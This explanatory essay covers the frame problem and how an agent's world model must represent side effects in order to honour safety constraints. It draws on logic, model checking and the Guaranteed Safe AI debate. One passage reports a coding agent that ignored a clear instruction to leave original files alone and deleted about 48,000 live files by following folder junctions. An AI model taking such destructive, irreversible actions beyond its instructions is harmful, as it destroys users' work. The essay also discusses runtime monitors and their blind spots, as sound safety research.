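# The Frame Problem and Safety Constraints: Which Side Effects an Agent's World Model Must Represent

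## The frame problem and the kinds of adequacy

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while working out how a program could prove, in formal logic, that a plan would reach its goal. The problem bears on the safety of artificial agents (programs that choose and carry out actions) because many safety instructions concern things that should not change. An agent told not to destroy unsaved work can obey only if it can tell which work has no copy elsewhere and which of its actions would destroy that work.

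### A disk that is too full

A 100 GB disk holds 95 GB of data, and an agent must bring its usage below 90%. The agent may act on only three items, which are old.log (4 GB, with a copy on tape), paper (8 GB, with no copy), and cache (7 GB, with a copy on tape). It can delete each item or copy it to tape, so it has six possible actions. Deleting cache stops a payroll service.

The agent cannot change the other 76 GB, so disk use after any plan is 76 GB plus the sizes of the remaining items. Deleting old.log leaves the disk 91% full, which is not enough. Deleting cache brings it to 88% but stops payroll, and deleting paper brings it to 87% but destroys the only copy. The safe plan is to copy paper to tape and then delete it from the disk.

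The disk example extends a scenario from Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), in which a software robot with the same 90% target deletes irreplaceable files that it never backed up to tape. They assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has fully predictable effects. All three assumptions fail on real computers, but the disk example keeps them because the frame problem appears even when they hold.

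A *fluent* is a fact or quantity that can change over time. The example has seven yes-or-no fluents: `exists` and `on_tape` for each of the three items, and `running(payroll)`. Disk use changes too, but the agent can compute it from the three `exists` fluents. A *state* is the values of all fluents at one moment. At the start, every fluent is true except `on_tape(paper)`. McCarthy and Hayes used a much larger concept, the *situation*, which is the complete state of the universe at an instant. They accepted that nobody would ever describe one in full. They defined a fluent as a function that takes a situation and returns a value. An *action* is something an agent does that leads from one situation to another.

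A *world model* is what an agent uses to predict how its actions change the world. People can write it by hand as a list of rules, or a machine can learn it. Current usage is much the same. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a world model as predicting the consequences of an agent's actions. The world model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) generates text predicting what an agent will observe next, for instance in a computer terminal, based on the history so far and the current action.

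A *safety constraint* is a condition that rules out certain states or changes, regardless of the task. The two in the example are that every item must always exist on the disk or on tape and that payroll must keep running. A *side effect* is a change caused by the agent's actions that was not part of its stated goal. Payroll stopping is a side effect of deleting cache. The new tape copy in the safe plan is also a side effect, but a harmless one, so an agent that avoided every side effect would have to reject its only good plan.

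### What logic leaves open

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in an example about a telephone call. A caller wants to talk to someone by looking up their number and dialling it. The premises seem sufficient: the caller has a phone book and a telephone, the other person is in the book and at home, looking up a number gives the caller knowledge of it, and dialling it while the other person is at home leads to a conversation. But it doesn't follow that the plan will work, because the premises don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house.

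To complete the proof, McCarthy and Hayes added to the premise about looking up numbers the conditions that the other person stays put and the caller keeps the telephone. They called these additions "quite ad hoc" and noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn such conditions. A condition stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged is usually called a *frame axiom*.

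Ordinary deduction doesn't assume that things stay as they are. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every case that fits the premises. Premises that don't mention the telephone fit both the case where it disappears and the case where it stays, so they don't imply that it stays.

In the disk example, the effects of every action fit in a table. Each entry gives a fluent's value after the action, and a dash means that the action cannot affect the fluent.

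| Action | exists (old.log) | exists (paper) | exists (cache) | on_tape (old.log) | on_tape (paper) | on_tape (cache) | running (payroll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete old.log | false | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| delete paper | – | false | – | – | – | – | – |
| delete cache | – | – | false | – | – | – | false |
| copy old.log | – | – | – | true | – | – | – |
| copy paper | – | – | – | – | true | – | – |
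| copy cache | – | – | – | – | – | true | – |

Six actions and seven fluents make 42 pairs, of which seven are effects. Six of these are direct. The seventh, payroll stopping after cache is deleted, is an *indirect effect* because the deletion's direct effect causes it, and it brings difficulties of its own. The remaining 35 pairs are non-effects, and none of them can be derived by logic alone.

Once paper is deleted, disk use is at most 76 + 4 + 7 = 87 GB, whatever has happened to the other two items. The goal depends on what the plan changes, so the agent can prove that the safe plan reaches it without using any frame axioms. To prove that the plan is safe, the agent needs seven of the 35 non-effects, because the constraints depend almost entirely on what the plan doesn't change. Copying paper must not change payroll or the tape copies of old.log and cache, and deleting paper must not change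 payroll or any of the three tape copies.

Without the frame axioms, the agent misapplies the constraints in a way that depends on its default. An agent that acts only when it can prove an action safe will refuse the safe plan, because it can't find a proof. An agent that acts unless it can prove harm is worse. Suppose it considers deleting the file paper straight away. To prove harm, it would have to show that paper would then be on neither the disk nor tape. It can show that paper would be gone from the disk. But it has no axiom saying that deleting a file leaves the tape unchanged, so it can't rule out that the deletion would create a tape copy, and it goes ahead.

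Six general statements, such as "copying any item leaves the existence of every item as it was", can replace the 35 specific ones. But the writer still needs a statement for each kind of action paired with each kind of fluent, along with the exceptions, and the reasoning program still has to apply the statements to particular items. If the disk holds 1,000 files and payroll depends on just one of them, there are 2,000 actions and 2,001 fluents, hence 2,001 effects and 3,999,999 non-effects.

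Counts in the literature vary somewhat. *SmartPM* (2018) puts the number of unchanging facts at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, which would be 84 for the disk. The doubling makes sense if one states separately that a true fluent stays true and that a false one stays false, which would turn the 35 non-effects into 70. Either way, the number grows with the product of actions and fluents, while the number of effects grows roughly with the number of actions. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* identifies two problems: the person writing the axioms has to think of them all, and the program has to reason efficiently with so many.

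The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action does not change without listing every non-effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved it. The wider philosophical problem is how a reasoner could determine which of its beliefs are relevant to what it is doing, when almost any of them might be. Philosophers still dispute whether and how that is possible.

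A solution in logic does not automatically carry over to systems that don't reason in logic. *ProRAC* (2025) links the errors that language models make when reasoning about actions to the frame problem, to overlooked indirect effects, and to the difficulty of listing everything an action requires to work. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) applies the 1969 remedy in English, using a language model prompt that contains a slot headed "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules" and an instruction not to predict any change that the rules exclude.

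### Metaphysical, epistemological and heuristic adequacy

McCarthy and Hayes came to the frame problem through the more general question of what makes a representation of the world good enough for a machine to act on. They distinguished three kinds of adequacy.

A representation is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts one is interested in. A description of the world as particles, with forces between each pair, is adequate in this sense. So is a description of the disk and the tape as two long strings of bits, with about 800 billion bits for the disk alone, since nothing about the files contradicts it. But this is a weak test, because a person who knows that paper has no tape copy has no practical way to say so in bits.

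A representation has *epistemological adequacy* for a person or machine if that person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. The particle description lacks it because it gives no practical way to express "John is at home". McCarthy's later glossary, *A Lot of Concepts*, adds the example of wind. Someone standing outside knows roughly where the wind comes from, how strong it is and how gusty, but the equations of fluid flow, with the density, temperature and velocity of the air at every point, give no practical way to express this. By contrast, an operator who has looked through the tape index can use the seven fluents of the disk example to record that `on_tape(paper)` is false without knowing anything about bits.

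A representation is adequate only "for a given person or machine." If the agent cannot read the tape index, it doesn't know whether paper is on tape. A language that allows only yes or no cannot express that uncertainty, so the seven fluents that serve the operator well are inadequate for the agent.

A representation is *heuristically adequate*, in the 1969 sense, if its language can express the reasoning someone actually uses to solve the problem. In the disk example, the language would have to express both facts like "old.log takes up 4 GB" and reasoning steps like "more than 5 GB must be deleted, so deleting old.log alone isn't enough". McCarthy and Hayes offered this idea tentatively and made little use of it.

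Eight years later McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the epistemological and heuristic notions into a test. The test uses a robot whose inputs become sentences in a database that also contains a general theory of how the relevant part of the world works. Other sentences are added only if they follow logically from those already there, and whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears, the robot emits X. The theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by making the deductions the theory allows. It is heuristically inadequate if it passes that test but no program running at a reasonable speed could do the job with any representation of the same facts.

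The 1969 definition of epistemological adequacy concerns whether one can express what one knows, while the 1977 definition concerns whether the right action follows from what the theory contains. A theory with the seven fluents, the seven effects and no frame axioms fails the 1977 test for a robot that must act safely, because the safety of the safe plan doesn't follow from it. It is less clear whether the theory passes the 1969 test. Its language can express everything the operator knows, including each non-effect, but the 1969 definition requires that this can be done "practically", and there are four million non-effects to write down. McCarthy and Hayes judged their formalism to be far from epistemologically adequate, and they listed the frame problem among the difficulties it raised.

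The heuristic notion changed more. It began as a question about which reasoning steps a language can express and became one about speed. The 1977 version is also a very lenient test, because a theory fails only when every possible program and every possible data structure has failed. An agent that is too slow may just have a bad program. For someone who has to build or judge a constraint, it is simpler and more useful to call a model heuristically adequate if the agent's own reasoning can reach its conclusions from the model in the time available.

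### Two ways for a constraint to fail

McCarthy's test measures a theory against a goal, and adding a constraint changes the goal. Suppose the agent's model contains only the three `exists` fluents and the sizes. This model is adequate if the only instruction is to get below 90%, and the agent will find that deleting either paper or cache does it in one step. Now add the constraint that the agent must not destroy unsaved work. In this model, copying paper to tape changes nothing, so the safe plan and the destructive one end in the same state. More computing time won't help the agent tell them apart, because the model cannot express the harm.

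The constraint can also fail when the model has every fluent and axiom it needs, because the agent cannot derive the harm before it has to act. Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless before carrying it out. They rejected the idea as computationally intractable and settled for a narrower language of constraints that a planner could check quickly. For the disk with 1,000 files, the 2,000 possible actions yield four million sequences of two steps and eight billion of three, and checking each one against the constraints would take a long time. Slow derivation calls for a better method or a simpler constraint, rather than the change to the model that a missing fluent requires.

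In practice it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported in September 2026 that a developer had told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Part of the agent's job was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The agent did not recognise the junctions as pointers, and its cleanup followed them and deleted around 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and 48,218 were live. The story is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

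The instruction in this case was clear and covered exactly the files that the agent destroyed. The agent did not connect emptying one folder with losing the contents of another. If its model of the file system could not represent a folder that points to another folder, it could not represent the harm either, and longer reflection would not have helped. But a language model's training text very probably included descriptions of such folders, called junctions, in which case the agent could have used that information but failed to do so in time. Checking each folder's type before deletion would have prevented the loss in either case, though someone would first have had to realise that the constraint depended on folder types.

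## Working back from a constraint to the variables a model needs

Anyone building a model for a constraint first has to work out which facts the model must contain, such as folder types.

A simplified model leaves facts out by merging states that differ only in those facts. For example, the model with only the three `exists` fluents merges states that differ only in whether paper has a tape copy, which is why it can't distinguish the safe plan from the destructive one. A model is *sufficient* for a constraint if it never merges two states where the same actions would satisfy the constraint in one and violate it in the other.

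### When a model may merge two states

Testing a model directly against this definition would mean comparing every possible plan from every pair of merged states, and there is no limit to the number of plans. A condition called *bisimulation* requires a check of single steps only. Write s ~ t when the model merges states s and t, and T(s, a) for the state that action a leads to from s. The merging is a bisimulation if, whenever s ~ t:

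- the constraint allows both s and t or forbids both, and
- T(s, a) ~ T(t, a) for every action a.

A plan is safe from a state if the constraint allows that state and every state the plan then passes through. Under a bisimulation, every plan is safe from both of any two merged states s and t, or from neither. The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. A plan with no actions visits only the starting state, and the constraint allows both s and t or neither. If the claim holds for every plan of n actions and every merged pair, it also holds for a plan of n + 1 actions that begins with a. Action a leads from s and t to T(s, a) and T(t, a), which the model also merges, so the remaining n actions are safe from both or neither. Since the constraint also allows both s and t or neither, the whole plan is safe from s exactly when it is safe from t.

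Bisimulation is older than its use in planning. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces it to 1960 work on lumping together the states of random processes, and explains that the name comes from the ability of two bisimilar processes to simulate each other. Planning researchers usually define bisimulation with a reward instead of the verdict used here. The same conditions apply to a learned model but are harder to check.

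Bisimulation is a stricter requirement than sufficiency. Suppose payroll must keep running, and the model contains `running(payroll)`, `exists(cache)` and `on_tape(paper)` but not `exists(paper)`. Copying works only while an item is still on the disk, a condition left implicit in the earlier table of effects. Suppose also that neither of two merged states has a tape copy of paper, and that paper is on the disk only in the first. Copying paper creates a tape copy in the first state and does nothing in the second. The resulting states differ in `on_tape(paper)`, so the model does not merge them. The merging is therefore not a bisimulation, even though every plan affects payroll in the same way from both original states.

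Sufficiency requires only that merged states have the same set of safe action sequences, which is a weaker condition than bisimulation. It also lets a model leave out whatever happens after a violation, since no action sequence that starts in a forbidden state is safe. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes bisimulation as the strictest way of merging states and as very restrictive. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) gives an example of a simplified model that the original process can reproduce perfectly even though the merging is not a bisimulation. The advantage of bisimulation is that a person or program can check it one step at a time.

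### Following influences backwards

Model checkers are programs that search the possible behaviours of a hardware or software design for violations. Engineers who use them choose the variables by a procedure called *cone-of-influence reduction*:

1. List the fluents that the constraint mentions.
2. Add every fluent that can affect what some action does to a fluent on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

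When the procedure stops, the new values of the listed fluents depend only on the action and the old values of those fluents. If two states agree on every listed fluent, taking the same action in both leads to states that also agree on every listed fluent. The two original states also either both satisfy the constraint or both violate it, because the constraint mentions only listed fluents. Agreement on the listed fluents is therefore always a bisimulation.

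| What the model is for | Fluents mentioned | Fluents added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting disk use below 90% | `exists` for all three items | none | 3 |
| Keeping payroll running | `running(payroll)` | `exists(cache)` | 2 |
| Keeping every item on disk or tape | `exists` and `on_tape` for all three items | none | 6 |
| All of these | all seven | none | 7 |

Payroll runs only while cache exists, so protecting payroll needs two fluents. The task needs only the three `exists` fluents, so a model built for the task alone omits payroll. With 1,000 files on the disk, the payroll constraint would still need only two of the 2,001 fluents. The rule against losing items would need 2,000, but it splits into 1,000 conditions, one for each file. A plan obeys the rule exactly when it meets all of them, so a checker could use 1,000 small models instead of one large one.

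Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Task Scoping*, automated this backward search, starting from a goal. Removing the irrelevant parts of one Minecraft task cut a planner's time from over 57 minutes to just over three and a half minutes. They proved that every plan in the reduced problem also works in the original and that the reduction never loses the best plan. But "best" means only reaching the goal at the lowest total action cost. In their playroom example, moving a hand north sometimes flicks a thermostat. The program labels temperature a "side effect" while it runs, but temperature doesn't affect the goal, so the reduced problem omits it and treats moving north as the same action whether or not the hand flicks the thermostat.

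Applied to the disk problem, this method would drop payroll and the tape fluents. It would then drop the three copy actions, because they change none of the remaining fluents, and the reduced problem could not express the safe plan. Adding the constraints to the goal before reducing the problem fixes this. A goal describes only the final state, but that is enough here because no action restores a lost item or restarts payroll.

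Which variables a model needs depends on what counts as an influence. *Syntactic Abstraction of B Models to Generate Tests* (2010) compares ways of choosing variables for simplified models of software. The simplest method follows only the values that pass from one variable into another. It is efficient but may pick too few variables, so that the simplified model allows behaviours the original does not have. In the disk example, copying paper, when it works, always sets `on_tape(paper)` to true, so no value passes into it from `exists(paper)`. But `exists(paper)` determines whether the copying works, so a model without it would have to allow for both success and failure.

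The list can also grow much longer than necessary. Suppose payroll stops whenever the disk is full. Then every file affects payroll, and on the disk with 1,000 files the list grows from two fluents to 1,001. But this agent can only delete items or copy them to tape, so it can never fill the disk, and the model can safely ignore the effect of a full disk on payroll. Kumar and colleagues make a similar simplification when a condition holds at the start and none of the relevant actions disturbs it. Such simplifications are valid only for that starting state, and the one for payroll also requires that nobody else fills the disk.

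A finer method works on states instead of fluents. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) compares it to finding the smallest machine that recognises a given language. The method starts with two groups, the allowed states and the forbidden ones, and splits a group whenever the same action takes some of its members to one group and others to another. Payroll needs no split because, in every state that can arise with payroll running, deleting cache stops it and no other action does. The variable `running(payroll)` is therefore enough by itself.

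Finding this smaller model can be intractable in the worst case, and the model is easier to break. If the agent later gets a command for moving files to another disk, the two-fluent model already contains the rule that payroll needs cache, but with the one-fluent model someone has to remember that moving cache also stops payroll.

### Models that overstate what can happen

A sufficient model gives the right verdict on every plan. A model can be safe without being sufficient, because wrongly passing a plan is worse than wrongly rejecting one. A wrongly passed plan may permanently delete a file, while a wrong rejection means the agent has to find another plan or ask someone.

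This permits a model that *over-approximates*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. If an action can lead from state s to state t in the full model, it must be able to lead from the group containing s to the group containing t in the simplified one. A group counts as forbidden if any state in it is forbidden. Every real course of events then has a counterpart in the simplified model, so a plan that can't reach a forbidden group there can't reach a forbidden state in reality. However, a plan that can reach a forbidden group may still be safe in reality. *Abstraction and Refinement in Static Model-Checking* (2009) notes that simplified models in general usually preserve properties in only one direction, and that a violation in the simplified model may not exist in the original.

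How much the false alarms matter depends on where the model is vague. Suppose the agent can't read the tape index. An over-approximating model treats every item as possibly missing from tape until the agent has copied it. It raises a false alarm over deleting old.log, which does have a tape copy, but the vagueness doesn't matter here because the model still allows the safe plan of copying paper and then deleting it.

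Suppose instead that nobody knows which item payroll depends on. If the model treats every deletion as one that might stop payroll, it raises one true alarm and two false ones. That leaves no plan, so the disk stays 95% full. The operator can fix this by establishing that payroll doesn't use paper, without finding out exactly what payroll does depend on.

### Chance and memory

If actions have uncertain results, the condition on single steps becomes one about probabilities. For each action, two merged states must have the same probability of leading to each group. Let p(s, w) be the probability that plan w is safe from s. For an allowed state s and a plan that starts with action a and continues with w,

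p(s, aw) = Σ P(G | s, a) · p(G, w),

where the sum runs over the groups G. The quantities on the right are the same for any two merged states, so the same induction shows that every plan is equally likely to violate the constraint from both.

Suppose the operator has two tape drives, and copying fails unnoticed 1% of the time on one and 2% of the time on the other. If the constraint allows up to a 1.5% chance of losing paper, the safe plan is acceptable on only the first drive, so the model must record which drive is in use. But a model that merges drives only when their failure rates are exactly equal would also have to distinguish rates of 1% and 1.0001%. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that slight changes in the numbers can lead to completely different groupings, and it uses a measure of distance between states instead. A cautious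 model could also merge the two drives by using the worse failure rate for both, but it would then raise a false alarm whenever the better drive is in use.

Some constraints depend on what has already happened. Suppose the operator can restart payroll and tolerates one interruption a day but not two. All seven fluents can have the same values before the first interruption and before the second, so they don't determine whether an action that interrupts payroll is allowed. An eighth fluent that records whether payroll has already been interrupted that day distinguishes the two states.

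*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies harms of this kind, called non-Markovian because they depend on the sequence of earlier states and actions as well as on the present ones. Its example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The user may tolerate this occasionally but not often, and navigation does not require a model to count puddles.

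Their method learns the missing memory from past journeys that people have labelled by how bad the side effects were. The memory is a *finite state controller*, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of internal nodes during the journey. It takes in facts such as whether the car is in a puddle, whether pedestrians are near and whether the car's speed is high, and outputs a category of harm at the end of the journey. The planner then treats each pair of a world state and a controller node as a single state, and looks for a policy that keeps each category of harm below a set frequency without giving up more than a set amount of performance. The method did better than the previous best one on two test domains.

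Adding this memory multiplies the number of states by the number of nodes. A fixed number of nodes also can't capture every rule. One version of the example counts it as a mild harm if the car drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of the journey. On journeys of unlimited length, no finite machine can track that proportion exactly. More basically, Srivastava and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the list of facts the controller can observe. The controller can learn how many splashes are too many only because that list includes puddles and pedestrians.

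### Relevance in an open world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the demand for a sufficient model from disks and cars to advanced AI in general. Its framework combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the chance that it doesn't. It requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them if feasible. The detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work, so the model need not be complete.

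They let the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. They also show how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

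It is hard to know that the full model includes everything relevant. Cone-of-influence reduction can follow only the influences that somebody has written into that model. If the operator doesn't know that payroll uses cache, the procedure starts with `running(payroll)`, adds nothing, and yields a model in which deleting cache is safe. The proof of safety is valid in that model, but deleting cache still stops payroll. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough.

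A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* made the objection more precise. Proving that a program behaves as its author wants is hard but within reach of current techniques, whereas proving that it harms nothing elsewhere requires first listing every way the rest of the world could be harmed. The commenter's example is a program whose innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. A proof that rules this out would need a description of that server, and living things are far harder to describe than servers.

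Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit list of assumptions can still be incomplete. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. That may hold for deliberate harm, but an agent can cause side effects without foreseeing them, such as stopping payroll because its model is poor.

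Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, relies mainly on over-approximation. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann suggests, one could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but Ammann accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The test replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one. But it depends on already knowing that infection requires entry into a cell, and it doesn't cover harms that arise in other ways.

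Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares predictions with observations while the system runs and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. The monitor catches errors only in what it observes. If it tracked only disk use, it would record the cache disappearing and usage falling to 88%, as predicted, but would not detect that payroll had stopped.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where we are uncertain which theory of the world is true. Its method multiplies each theory's plausibility, given the data, by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has plausibility 5% and predicts that deleting cache will certainly stop payroll, while another has plausibility 95% and predicts a 1% risk. The weighted average risk is about 6%, but the products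 are 0.05 and 0.0095, so the method picks the first theory and treats the risk as 100%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true risk is no higher than the one predicted by the theory picked in this way. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to start with some plausibility. If no candidate connects the cache with payroll, the guarantee doesn't apply, which is the open-world objection stated mathematically. The method still helps when somebody suspects the connection but can't yet prove it. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the wider research programme can succeed.

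Another reply is to choose problems with few relevant effects. Ammann thinks the framework is unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid. Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, defends its use for a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof then covers the machine, and a safety board judges whether the sequences are safe. This is a good answer for such machines, but it covers much less than the framework originally aimed to. A critic who had attended the workshop where the framework took shape commented on Ammann's post, complaining that its advocates cite closed domains to show that it is feasible but the general danger from AI to show that it is important.

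The main attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. Its original aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that research to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems controlled by software and made cybersecurity the main area of application.

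Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still aims to reach energy, transport and medical devices. ARIA attributed the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of certifying relevance. Still, the new focus is consistent with the objection, since Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and the commenter on Dickson's essay thought the kind of proof needed for a firewall's own behaviour was feasible. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and part of the programme is developing ways to help people find hidden assumptions.

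## Stating what an action leaves unchanged

Once the builder has chosen the fluents, the model still needs a way to conclude that most of them stay the same when the agent acts. Logicians have devised several. The choice between them is largely a matter of convenience if the builder knows every effect of every action, but it matters more when the builder has missed one. Suppose nobody has mentioned that payroll uses cache, so the model contains only six of the seven effects. The model's implications for deleting cache then depend on how it handles persistence.

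### Writing the frame axioms out

Write do(a, s) for the situation that results when the agent performs action a in situation s, and give each fluent the situation as an extra argument. Two of the 35 frame axioms for the disk are then:

on_tape(paper, s) → on_tape(paper, do(delete(paper), s))

running(payroll, s) → running(payroll, do(copy(paper), s))

The arrow means "if … then". These axioms imply two facts that the safe plan relies on: deleting paper from the disk leaves a tape copy of it intact, and copying paper does not stop payroll.

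Writing such axioms one at a time, and only after thinking about each pair, gives a builder some protection against ignorance. If nobody has considered what deleting cache does to payroll, the model contains neither an effect axiom nor a frame axiom for that pair. An agent then can't prove anything about what the deletion does to payroll, so if it needs a proof of safety, it won't delete cache. But few people would write 35 axioms one by one, let alone four million. They would write "deleting any item leaves payroll as it was", which covers cache even though nobody has checked it.

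Correcting the mistake later is awkward too. Classical logic is *monotonic*, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose someone learns about cache and adds the missing effect but forgets to change the general axiom. The model now implies that payroll is both running and stopped after the deletion. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the agent could prove any plan safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of a frame axiom that overlooks an exception. Moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint.

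### Persistence by default

A more convenient rule, the *common sense law of inertia*, would be that a fluent keeps its value unless there is evidence to the contrary. The list of exceptions is open-ended, so the rule requires a *non-monotonic* logic, in which new information can remove an old conclusion. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) give the example of a student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student expects to meet next Thursday until learning that the adviser will be out of town.

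One such logic is *circumscription*. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, introduced it to formalise the way people jump to the conclusion that the things they can show to have some property are the only things that have it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, then applied it to the frame problem, with abnormality as the property. For any fluent F, a single rule replaces the frame axioms:

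F(s) ∧ ¬Ab(F, a, s) → F(do(a, s))

Ab(F, a, s) means that doing action a in situation s is abnormal with respect to the fact F. If F is true in s and Ab(F, a, s) is false, F stays true after a. The builder adds the known exceptions, for example that deleting paper is abnormal with respect to `exists(paper)`.

Circumscription then keeps abnormality to a minimum. Call each complete course of events that fits the premises a "history" (logicians say "model", which could be confused with a world model). A history is *minimal* if no other history's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal history.

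If nobody has recorded that payroll uses cache, no premise makes deleting cache abnormal with respect to payroll. Payroll therefore keeps running in every minimal history, and the agent can prove that the deletion is harmless. Adding the missing effect later removes that conclusion without causing a contradiction. This makes the rule easier to correct than a list of frame axioms, but until someone adds the effect, the agent treats the wrong conclusion as proven.

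### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy tried the method on blocks that can be moved and painted, hoping that in every minimal history moving one block would leave the others alone. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how this hope failed. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, showed the flaw with a much simpler story, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. It has four premises:

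1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting a loaded gun kills the person, which is abnormal with respect to being alive.
4. Facts persist unless something is abnormal.

In the history everyone expects, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies, so the only abnormality is that the shot ends a life. The premises also allow a history in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives, so the only abnormality is that waiting unloads the gun.

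The strange history is minimal because every history must contain an abnormal shot or an abnormal wait. The gun must be loaded just after the loading action. If it is still loaded when the wait ends, premise 3 makes the shot abnormal; otherwise, premise 4 makes the wait abnormal. The two histories above each contain a different one of these abnormalities and no others, so neither history's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, and both are minimal. It therefore follows only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

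Conflicts between defaults were already familiar. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, the two rules don't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott were surprised to find the same trouble with only one rule. The persistence rule conflicts with itself because assuming normality at one moment can force an abnormality at another. Reasoning forwards from the loading gives the expected history. The strange history comes from assuming that the shot left the person alive, then reasoning backwards that the gun was not loaded and that the wait must have unloaded it.

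The same flaw can hide a harm on the disk even when the builder knows about it. Suppose the model states that deleting cache, if cache exists, removes it and stops payroll. The agent considers copying old.log and then deleting cache. The expected history has two abnormalities, one for cache and one for payroll, both during the deletion. In a rival history, cache vanishes while the agent is copying old.log, so the deletion finds nothing to delete and payroll keeps running. That history has only one abnormality, but it isn't one of the other two, so both histories are minimal. The agent therefore can't prove that its plan will stop payroll, and if it acts unless it can prove harm, it will go ahead. If it had considered deleting cache immediately, it would have found the harm, because it knows that cache exists at the start.

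### Repairing the default

One repair is to prefer histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this idea, which is called *chronological minimisation*, and another version of circumscription lets the builder choose to minimise earlier abnormalities first. The gun then stays loaded and the cache stays on the disk until the agent deletes it, as expected.

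Hanks and McDermott objected that someone first has to work out which histories are right and then devise an axiom that selects them, so the preference determines the conclusions and the axiom only encodes it. They wrote that circumscription axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations". They also pointed out that the preference for late change isn't always right. If years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded. Tape copies raise the same problem, because the default assumes they last forever, but real tapes wear out and operators reuse them.

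A different repair used the *frame default*, which Raymond Reiter had proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a fluent holds before an action and one can consistently assume that it still holds afterwards, one concludes that it does. Hanks and McDermott reported that Reiter's logic also had the shooting problem. But as Lifschitz points out, they had tested it with McCarthy's abnormality rule, not the frame default. For years nobody used the frame default to describe a particular domain.

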